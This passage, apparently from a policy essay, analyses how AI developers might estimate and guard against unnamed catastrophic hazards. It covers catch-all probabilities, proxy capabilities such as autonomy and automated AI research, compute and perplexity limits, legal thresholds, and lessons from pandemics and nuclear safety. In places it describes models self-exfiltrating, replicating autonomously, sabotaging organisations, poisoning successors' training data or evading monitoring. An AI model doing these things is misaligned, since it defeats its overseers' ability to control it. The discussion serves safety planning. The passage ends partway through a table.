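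The Dutch doctors' answers fit this surprisingly well. Across three cases, their lists of three options added up to 121% or 122%, so c is about 21 percentage points. Lists of six should then add up to about 185%, and the actual totals were 182%, 168% and 198%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a pull that strong would keep every diagnosis's average at 21% or higher, and the doctors gave one diagnosis 9% on the short list and 6% on the long one.

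People's estimates also depend on how a list divides the possibilities. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich argued in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people start by giving equal shares to whatever possibilities they have in mind and adjust too little from there. People tend to think of two possibilities when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, but seven when asked which day will be hottest. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the studies with 603 Americans. They mostly found the effect, but it was generally weaker, and it did not appear in questions about share prices. In the weather question, people on average put the chance that Sunday would *not* be the hottest day at 66% with the first wording and 71% with the second, while equal shares would give 50% and 86%.

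Even a weak effect of this kind could skew a safety team's estimates. With four named hazards and a catch-all, an equal share for each category is 20%. If the team splits each named hazard into three, an equal share falls below 8%. The team might then lower its estimate for the catch-all just because it had described the same four hazards in more detail.

### Attempts to correct the bias

Witteman and colleagues recommend requiring the answers to add up to 100% and replacing vague options such as "other" with well-defined events. The second recommendation works for doctors, who can look up more diagnoses. A safety team can follow it only for hazards that somebody has already described, which no longer belong in the catch-all.

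The team could still unpack the catch-all into broad kinds, such as accidents that require many copies of a model or harms that take years to appear. This would probably raise the catch-all's figure, and might also give testers an idea of what to look for. But the higher figure wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. No one could check the doctors' 50% or 69% against a correct answer, and a team could push its own figure as high as it liked by adding more kinds.

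Unpacking can also lower people's estimates if they are given the probabilities instead of having to estimate them. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* examines the finding that learning about several routes to an outcome, each with its own probability, makes the outcome seem less likely. In six experiments, the effect came at least partly from a small proportion of participants who gave very low estimates, and it shrank when the experimenters helped people understand the figures. A developer that publishes a row of small probabilities should therefore print the total beside them.

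### How to update a catch-all

Suppose a team has settled on a figure, tests its model and finds nothing wrong. To work out how much less to worry about unlisted hazards, the team needs to know how probable a clean result would be if the model had one. For the runaway drug orders, that probability is 100%, because the tests never involve more than one copy of the model. For emergent misalignment, it might be much lower. For "everything else", it is an average over hazards nobody has described, weighted by probabilities nobody knows. The philosopher Abner Shimony raised this problem for scientific theories in 1970.

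The missing number can make a large difference. Say the team starts with a 10% chance that the model has a listed hazard, 10% that it has an unlisted one, and 80% that it has neither. (Ignore the chance that it has both.) A clean result has a 20% probability if there is a listed hazard, 100% if there is none, and x if there is an unlisted one. By Bayes' rule,

P(unlisted hazard, given a clean result) = 0.1x / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1x + 0.8)

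If x is 10%, the team's 10% falls to 1.2%. If x is 50%, it falls to 5.7%. If x is 100%, it rises to 10.9%, because the tests are evidence against a listed hazard but not against an unlisted one. The team cannot use the tests to choose among these figures.

Shimony suggested assigning no probability to the catch-all and treating every other probability as conditional on one of the named hypotheses being true. The team would then report a 2.4% chance of a listed hazard, assuming that there are no unlisted ones. That is honest as long as the assumption is reported with the figure, but such caveats tend to disappear before the number reaches politicians, as Downer complains about nuclear risk.

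Wesley Salmon proposed in 1990 that scientists compare theories only with each other. In the example, the odds of a listed hazard against no hazard fall from 1 in 8 to 1 in 40, whatever x is. These ratios are enough for choosing between two theories, but they don't provide the total risk, which a company needs when deciding whether to release a model.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) let the catch-all stay in the calculation as a symbol with no assigned value. The team could then let x run from 0 to 100% and report that the chance of an unlisted hazard is between 0 and 10.9%. The range is wide, but it shows that the clean result could not have raised the figure by even one point, and that any claim of a large reduction depends on an assumption about x.

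Past surprises give a more practical estimate of x. If a company has had ten unpleasant surprises and seven of the models involved had passed every test, 70% is a reasonable first guess. In medicine, x isn't needed, because records show how often approved drugs later turn out to have a safety problem. Both approaches assume that the next surprise will be like past ones, which is a strong assumption for catastrophes. They still seem better than the alternatives for a company that has to produce a number.

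When someone names a new hazard, the obvious way to give it a probability is to take some from the catch-all. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" and pointed out that it leaves less and less for each new idea. If a team starts with 10% in the catch-all and each discovery takes half of what is left, only 0.3% remains after five discoveries, so the team is almost certain that it won't be surprised again even though it has already been surprised five times. Reverse Bayesianism avoids this by shrinking every entry in proportion. But repeated surprises are a reason to make the catch-all larger, which neither rule does.

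### Toby Ord's one in thirty

The best-known estimate for a catch-all of this kind comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. He assigned 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, about 1 in 1,000 to nuclear war, and 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and to unforeseen risks from human activity.

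Ord did not calculate this figure from data, and he warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For unforeseen risks, that gives a range of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. His main argument is that scientists who listed the existential risks of the coming century in 1930 would have missed most of the ones in his book. They couldn't have listed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938, and genetic engineering and computers came later. Ord saw no sign that people had since slowed down in finding or creating new risks.

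That argument supports a substantial number, but it doesn't lead to 1 in 30 in particular. Taken literally, it suggests something much higher. Almost all the man-made risk in Ord's table would have been unforeseen in 1930, whereas he assigns just under a fifth of today's risk to the unforeseen. The rocket record points the same way. The smallest margin that Benjamin and colleagues recommend for a new system makes the unlisted risk about as large as the listed risk, and Ord's named risks add up to about 16%. (The comparison is rough, because their margins include underrated risks too.)

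The estimate could be lower than the 1930 comparison implies, for three reasons. Nobody in 1930 was looking for existential risks, whereas a small field now does so full-time. A technology that nobody has thought of also needs time to be developed and become dangerous, which leaves fewer of the hundred years in which it could do harm. And if advanced AI invents the technology, it isn't clear whether to count the catastrophe under AI or under unforeseen risks. On balance, 1 in 30 still seems more likely to be too low than too high, but an estimate of 1 in 100 couldn't be shown to be wrong.

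In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord discussed how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*, but he gave no new figure for unforeseen risks. It is hard to think what news could have led him to one. A treaty or a war can change an estimate of nuclear risk, but a risk has to be identified before it can be reported, and it then no longer counts as unforeseen.

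### What a developer can do with a catch-all

Suppose the company with the drug-ordering model adds a line for everything else and, by luck, gives it the correct 0.5% a year. Its reported risk rises from 1% to 1.5%. If its board won't accept more than 1.2%, the new line would delay the release. The safety team can also use the line to argue for spending some of its budget on open-ended searches. Whoever reviews the list next year has to ask whether the figure is still reasonable. Anthropic has included such a residual term for pathways its analysis doesn't cover.

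A catch-all line helps people account for unlisted problems less than it appears to. Every chart in the car experiment had an "all other problems" entry, but students whose charts were missing three branches still gave that entry less than half the weight it should have had.

The engineers get even less from it, because they can't test for "everything else" or use the entry to choose a safeguard. Two weeks of antibiotics in every hospital would save many lives in the drug accident but do nothing about a stolen model. Tighter security would do the reverse, but the entry would be 0.5% in either case.

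## Autonomy, AI research automation and general capability as proxies

Engineers can't test directly for hazards no one has named, but they can test for an ability that many of those hazards would require. Perhaps most ways a model could cause a catastrophe require it to work for days without human help. If so, a developer can measure how long its models work unaided and add safeguards once they reach a certain level, without describing any of the catastrophes. A broad, measurable ability that serves as such a warning is called a *proxy capability*. OpenAI's 2023 tripwires were an early attempt to find such capabilities.

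### Three conditions

A proxy capability protects people from an unlisted hazard only if it meets three conditions:

- *Dependence*: the hazard can't occur unless a model has the capability.
- *Timing*: models reach the threshold early enough for the developer to put safeguards in place before the hazard arrives.
- *Transfer*: the safeguards that the threshold triggers also work against the hazard.

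The time available to prepare for a hazard depends on where the threshold is and how fast the developer's models improve. Suppose the models gain one point a month on some scale, and an unlisted hazard becomes possible six points above the threshold. The developer has six months to prepare after its models reach the threshold, or three if they improve twice as fast. If the hazard becomes possible below the threshold, the developer gets no warning.

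A proxy can do fairly well on each condition and still do badly overall. Suppose 70% of the unlisted risk depends on the capability, the threshold comes in time for 60% of that, and the safeguards prevent half of that. The proxy then removes 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21% of the unlisted risk. Nobody knows the real percentages, but we can work out which kinds of hazard a particular proxy would miss.

### Autonomy

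Much of the early work on proxies concerned *autonomous replication*. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment and colleagues at what is now METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, asked whether an AI agent could acquire money and computers, copy itself onto the computers and adapt to obstacles. They gave four simple agents 12 tasks of this kind, and the agents completed only the easiest.

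Kinniment and colleagues wrote that systems with this ability could have "far-reaching and hard-to-anticipate consequences". Their argument applies whatever a model would do with its freedom, because people can limit almost any harm it might do by switching it off, but only until it can keep itself running in places they haven't allowed. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2023, when it described autonomy as a prerequisite for self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out of the company), self-improvement and acquiring resources.

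Dependence holds for hazards that involve an escaped model, but not for harm done by a model that people choose to keep running. Anthropic's February 2026 report analysed eight routes by which a model could sabotage a powerful organisation, and only one requires the model to copy itself out of the company. A model can poison the training data of its successors without leaving, for example. The copies in the runaway drug orders don't need to escape either, because hospitals pay for them to run.

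A lower threshold would catch some of these cases. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests for several levels of autonomy, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives separate results for basic precursor skills, simplified self-replication and simplified AI research. But a threshold low enough for the drug accident would apply to any model that can place orders by itself, which now includes ordinary commercial products. A developer would have to either treat most of its products as dangerous or weaken the safeguards until they imposed very little burden.

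Anthropic and OpenAI have made autonomy less important in their frameworks. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint", which led to more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to its Research Categories, which it does not track. Both companies kept a threshold for automated AI research.

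Safeguards against escape, such as protecting the model's weights and watching for unauthorised copies, work well against different hazards from a rogue model because they don't depend on its goals. They don't help when a model does an authorised job badly.

### Automated AI research

A threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. It also argues that automating AI research alone could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". Because "and more" includes threats the policy doesn't list, the AI research test also serves as a proxy for unlisted hazards.

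AI research automation is a proxy for how quickly hazards arrive. Suppose automated research produces a model in 2029 that has a dangerous new ability. Human researchers might have built the same model in 2035, so the hazard doesn't depend on automation, but people have lost six years in which they might have discovered it. The proxy gives no warning of hazards in models already in use.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

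1. Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automated AI research.

The second trigger requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at both twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

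"Double the rate" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough to double the rate, because twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress.

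The first trigger could easily come too late. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while humans choose the direction of research. AI progress might then speed up enormously even though the models could not replace the whole staff. METR therefore objected when Anthropic treated the absence of full automation as enough to call the risk low. The second trigger covers this gap in principle, but only if Anthropic can recognise or predict the acceleration. A modest acceleration has already begun. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

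METR also questioned how Anthropic had ruled the capability out. The February report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so the survey would have shown no problem even if everyone had put the chance at 40%. Five people at first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic questioned them, four changed to the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the report.

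The measurements have since become harder. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic discussed an unreleased system called Model 2 and said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A test that every new model passes can't show how close the next one is to a threshold. METR had recommended measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish some measures of its own, including how much of its AI research is done by AI.

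The second trigger also requires a judgement about causes. The best score on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic designed its rule to exclude jumps of that sort. But as AI does more of the research, it becomes harder to tell which advances people would have made without it.

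Anthropic faced this question in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted because of its hacking ability. The model's gains were above the previous trend. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations, Anthropic attributed the gains to advances by human researchers and decided that the trigger did not apply, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The decision may well have been right, but it shows that a developer whose model exceeds the trend may have to decide for itself whether the trigger applies.

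Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the highest level for AI self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI acknowledges that the second criterion is a "lagging indicator". By the time a model meets it, progress is already five times as fast, and the developer has much less time to prepare for what comes next.

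Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, thorough testing of its models' goals, and complete logs of important AI development, which AI systems will search for signs of trouble. These would help against theft, malicious insiders and misaligned models, including models with aims nobody has imagined. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry, which say that a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That would cover misuse nobody has described, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally. The drug accident involves no thief or malicious user, and logs of Anthropic's own research would not show what hospitals were ordering.

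### Training compute and capability indices

A broader approach is to measure how capable a model is overall. The simplest measure is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this measure appealed to regulators when developers improved models mainly by making them larger, because that required huge quantities of chips and energy, which governments could track. Governments could also roughly predict a model's capability from the resources used to train it.

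California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. But in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶. California's definition excludes those models, however capable they are.

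This happens because the same ability keeps getting cheaper. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed limit on compute therefore gives later and later warning. The problem extends to proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, as backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out on LessWrong. (Someone replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶, which is consistent with Kaplan's "most".)

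*Capability indices* measure what models can do, so more efficient training does not affect them in this way. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, and Anthropic has its own version. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that they use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

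where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a = 1, a model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult scores 50%, and one two units higher scores 88%. Statisticians choose the values of C and D that best fit all the results. They can then compare two models that have never taken the same test, and add harder benchmarks as old ones become too easy.

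An index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130, yearly progress seems to have doubled. On another scale that ranks them in the same order, they might score 100, 115 and 130, and progress would look steady. This is a problem for Anthropic's second trigger, which requires a doubling. It matters less for a fixed threshold, such as a score of 120, because that depends only on how models rank relative to the threshold, but someone still has to judge whether the threshold is low enough.

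### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, developers *pretrain* it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Its *loss* is

loss = average of −ln(p)

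where p is the probability it gave to each token that came next. If it always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Its *perplexity*, e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki uses the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models become. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but did not say where to put it or who would enforce it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

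Lorica observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that the measure has held up while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

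He doesn't say which ones, which makes timing difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear where on this scale. If people couldn't predict where mathematical breakthroughs would come, they probably can't predict where an undescribed hazard will. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids this problem. A developer that advances in small steps, and stops until it can monitor the results, can proceed without knowing where the hazards are, as long as each one becomes visible soon after it becomes possible and before it does irreversible harm.

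Kaplan supports sharing these measurements but has three objections to using the loss as a limit. His first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he uses:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

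A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A proxy needs to give an upper bound, because a developer that stays within the limit wants to know that its model can't yet do certain things.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Outsiders also can't easily compare developers, since each one measures loss on its own data and in its own units. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Using the proxy would then increase one of the risks it was meant to control.

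Kaplan would add three measures: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Letting any one of them trigger safeguards would catch more unlisted hazards than a limit on loss alone, and would make cheating harder. The ability to evade monitoring is especially useful to measure, because many other safeguards depend on people noticing trouble. But all these measures concern what one developer's models can do, so the drug orders would not change any of them.

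### How closely dangerous abilities follow general ability

A general measure can warn of an unlisted hazard only if the ability behind the hazard rises along with it. Some evidence suggests that hacking ability does. Lorica notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in cybersecurity, reasoning and mathematics. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview out of concern about its hacking ability, and the model also scored 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's general index. That trend had been rising 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. Someone watching only the index would have had good reason to check for new dangers.

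One model doesn't show how closely hacking skill follows general ability. A developer could learn more by removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training data and testing how well the model can still hack.

Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and the developer trains two versions of its successor, one with the material that teaches hacking most directly and one without it. The first version scores 90% and the second scores 75%. The second version gained 45 points without that material, which is three-quarters of the 60 points the first version gained.

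If a model could hack without having been deliberately taught to, the most likely explanation would be general skill at programming and reasoning. Such a result would support using general measures as proxies for dangerous abilities. But programming is unusually close to hacking, so even a clear result might not carry over to, say, the practical skills needed to grow a virus.

Anthropic's Model 2 is evidence that a particular ability can improve more than a model's general score indicates. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic had not given Model 2 the usual range of general skills because it was only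 for internal use. A developer that watched only the index might have treated Model 2 as a minor update, although it was well ahead at the work that worries Anthropic most.

Reinforcement learning makes such gaps more likely because developers can use it to train for particular tasks. A general measure is therefore most reliable for hazards that arise as a side effect of overall improvement, and less reliable when someone has trained a model intensively in one area, even for an innocent reason.

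### Mass use and narrow scientific models

Some hazards depend on how many people use a model, and these can appear even when its capabilities have not changed. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. That is a sensible reason to expect few new dangerous abilities, but a less capable model may be cheaper and so end up doing the same job in thousands more places. The drug-ordering model is harmless in ten hospitals but deadly in several thousand, even though its score on every index is the same.

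A developer could instead use a measure of deployment, such as requiring a review whenever copies of one model make more than 5% of a country's purchases of any essential good. This threshold would meet the first two conditions fairly well for the drug accident, because the accident needs many copies and 5% of purchases is probably too small a share to cause it. The review would still have to lead to a useful safeguard, such as a limit on the copies' total orders. The developer would also need to know what its customers use the model for, which it often doesn't.

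Narrow scientific models have the opposite problem, because they may be dangerous while doing badly on every general measure. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) described a model their company used to design medicines. The model normally penalised predicted toxicity, but for a conference on chemical and biological threats they changed it to reward toxicity. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and many that appeared to be new. Nobody made or tested these molecules, and making them would have been another obstacle.

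The researchers had worked in the field for years and said the possibility had never occurred to them. No proxy in a frontier safety framework would have prompted them to consider it, because their model could not run a business, do AI research or write a sentence, and it needed very little compute.

Regulators can set a lower threshold for such models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold covered biology because officials already knew biology could be dangerous. It would not have applied to a model trained on chemical structures, like the one Urbina and colleagues used, even if that model's training had exceeded 10²³ operations.

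## Outcome categories and safeguards that do not depend on the hazard

Some hazards show no early sign in a model's general abilities, so a developer may have to start from the harm and work backward. Any catastrophe kills people or deprives them of something essential, and the damage has to spread somehow. Lawmakers and researchers have defined risk categories by these features, and engineers have built safeguards that respond to trouble before anyone knows its cause.

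### Thresholds for deaths and damage

Two American states define catastrophic risk partly by its size. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both set the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The figure of 50 people is somewhat arbitrary; a California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier Californian draft required more than 100.

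By itself, such a threshold would cover any sudden catastrophe, whether or not anyone had named the hazard. But New York's law, like California's, also requires the model to have done something on a short list, such as evading control. Neither list covers the runaway drug orders, even if they kill thousands.

OpenAI uses similar numbers in its *Frontier Governance Framework* but counts only deaths. Its definition of systemic risk doesn't list types of conduct and could cover the drug accident. But OpenAI says the definition "currently addresses" four categories, and the accident fits none of them.

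The words "single incident" also exclude hazards whose harm builds up slowly, such as an AI tutor that damages children's reading over time. A shortage that kills patients in a thousand hospitals within a week probably counts as one incident.

Nobody can test a model for "more than 50 deaths", so these thresholds are most useful after something has gone wrong. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. California normally allows 15 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The whole drug accident would be over before then, and the developer might not have to report it at all, because both states base their definitions of a critical safety incident largely on the same narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

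A legislature could instead require a report whenever a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, whatever the model was doing. Officials would then hear about hazards that nobody had named, but only after people had died and someone had traced the deaths to the model.

### Classifying catastrophes by how they unfold

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, describe catastrophes by three features: the critical system that breaks down, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In their example, an asteroid hits the Earth because people lack the technology to deflect it. Dust then spreads around the planet and blocks the sunlight that food production needs.

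The critical systems range from the climate and the human body to food supplies and health services. Failures can spread through air and water, transport and digital networks, or things that replicate, such as viruses, computer worms and ideas. Prevention can fail because individuals make mistakes, institutions are badly run or countries cooperate poorly.

"Weaponised artificial intelligence" is one of the eight scenarios they classify, but the scheme also works for an accident. Suppose hospitals around the world use the drug-ordering model and buy from the same few factories:

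| Feature | What happens | A measure that would help | Other problems it would help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Health services run out of antibiotics | Hospitals keep two weeks of stock | A factory fire, a port strike or a cyberattack on wholesalers |
| Spread | Identical copies react to one another's orders | The developer caps the copies' combined orders | A software fault that makes every copy buy too much |
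| Failed prevention | The developer tests one copy at a time, and no regulator watches the total | A regulator tracks the share of purchases that each model makes | Other accidents caused by heavy dependence on one model |

Hospitals could decide to keep more stock without any theory about AI, because many different events can interrupt deliveries. Avin and colleagues make a similar point about food. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all darken the sky, so producing food without sunlight may deserve more attention than any one of these dangers alone would justify.

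The scheme can also help people find hazards. An analyst could take the way the drug accident spreads and apply it to a different system. For example, copies of a model that control household batteries might all start charging them at the first sign of a power shortage, making the shortage worse. Avin and colleagues recommend exploring neglected combinations like this in the hope of discovering unknown unknowns.

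They also say that even an exhaustive search of their categories could not guarantee against black swans, because someone has to list the critical systems first, and few people would think to include children's ability to follow a long argument. Their tables cover only the system and the spread. Adding failures of prevention would divide each scenario into many narrower ones, and they found it difficult to produce such a table.

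### Disease X and families of viruses

Public health agencies have tried to plan for diseases that no one has yet identified. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) drew up a short list of diseases that urgently needed research. In February 2018 it added *Disease X*, a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause disease in people.

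Disease X gave research funders a reason to ask which tools would help against almost any new pathogen. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, looked for *platforms*, methods scientists can adapt to a new pathogen by swapping in part of its genetic code or one of its proteins. By early 2019 it had backed platforms at Imperial College London, the University of Queensland and the German company CureVac.

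COVID-19 appeared at the end of that year. All three groups developed vaccines against it, but none won approval. The Queensland vaccine contained a fragment of an HIV protein, which caused false positives on HIV tests, and CureVac's was only about 48% effective.

The vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health did much better. It also used an adaptable platform, but the researchers could draw on earlier work on MERS, a related coronavirus that the WHO had listed by name. From that work, they knew how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. The first volunteer received the new vaccine on 16 March 2020, just over nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

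COVID-19 was therefore a better test of preparing for a family of viruses than of preparing for a complete unknown. The WHO has since put more emphasis on families. In 2024 it published an assessment of 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria, which together contain 1,652 pathogens. By studying a few "prototype" pathogens, scientists hope to learn things that also apply to their relatives, including undiscovered ones.

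A developer could likewise study one example from each broad kind of AI accident. A cap on combined orders that works for antibiotics would probably work for grain too. But related viruses resemble each other because they share ancestors, and nobody has shown that AI failures fall into families where a solution to one works for the rest.

Britain's experience shows the danger of preparing for only one member of a category. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. According to the strategy, officials could adapt its plans to another disease, such as SARS, but they largely abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. Planners had concentrated on coping with a pandemic and thought too little about preventing its spread, and Britain had no system ready to test people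 and trace their contacts on the scale needed.

The UK government's 2017 public risk register had separate entries for pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, and emerging infectious diseases, with up to 100. COVID-19, an emerging infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The general category had done little good because planners assumed an outbreak would be small. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry recommended that they consider a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single "reasonable worst case".

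### Restoring cooling before finding the cause

Before the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor operators mostly had *event-based* emergency procedures. They first worked out what had happened, such as a broken pipe, and then followed the instructions for that event. These instructions could be useless or harmful if the operators misdiagnosed the event or faced one that had no procedure.

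After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made plants rewrite their procedures, and the industry adopted *symptom-based* ones. Operators monitor a few functions that the plant must maintain, and they restore any that are failing, whatever the cause. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, operators check six things in order: that the chain reaction has stopped, the core is cool, heat can leave through the steam generators, the reactor vessel is safe from cracking, the containment building is intact, and the reactor's cooling system holds the right amount of water.

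These procedures guard against the mistake at Three Mile Island, where the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Operators now compare the coolant's temperature with its boiling point. At 70 times atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 286 °C. If the coolant is at 240 °C, they have a margin of 46 degrees and may be able to reduce the flow. If it has reached 286 °C, they have no margin and must keep pumping. They can decide this without knowing that a valve has stuck open.

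Diagnosis is still useful. The Westinghouse procedures include instructions for particular events because, for example, operators must know which steam generator is leaking before they can isolate it. Operators continue the six checks while following these instructions, and a serious problem found in any check takes priority over the other instructions.

Operators can respond to symptoms only if they can see them and have working equipment. Siu notes that operators at Fukushima lost instruments, communications and access to parts of the plant, and had to send messengers. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of alternating-current power and of normal access to cooling water after an external event worse than their designs allowed for. Plants did not have to identify the exact event in advance.

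A plant first relies on installed equipment such as batteries, then on portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally on supplies from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix. The equipment must be able to serve every reactor at the site at once. This requirement is sensible because Siu's review of 50 earthquake-related events found that when one reactor was affected, the others at the site usually were too.

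These measures add to the industry's defence in depth. Engineers try to prevent faults, correct small faults before they grow, stop accidents with safety systems, and limit the damage if fuel melts. If all this fails, the authorities evacuate people nearby. The later layers generally depend less on the cause of the accident, but more damage occurs before they take effect. An evacuation can protect people from the effects of a hazard nobody has named, although they may never be able to return home.

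### Which AI safeguards need a named topic

Some AI safeguards work only on a particular topic. A *classifier* for biological weapons, for example, is a program that looks for requests or answers about such weapons. A developer can use other safeguards without choosing a topic, but they still depend on how the harm happens:

| Safeguard | Needs a named topic? | Likely effect on the drug accident |
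|---|---|---|
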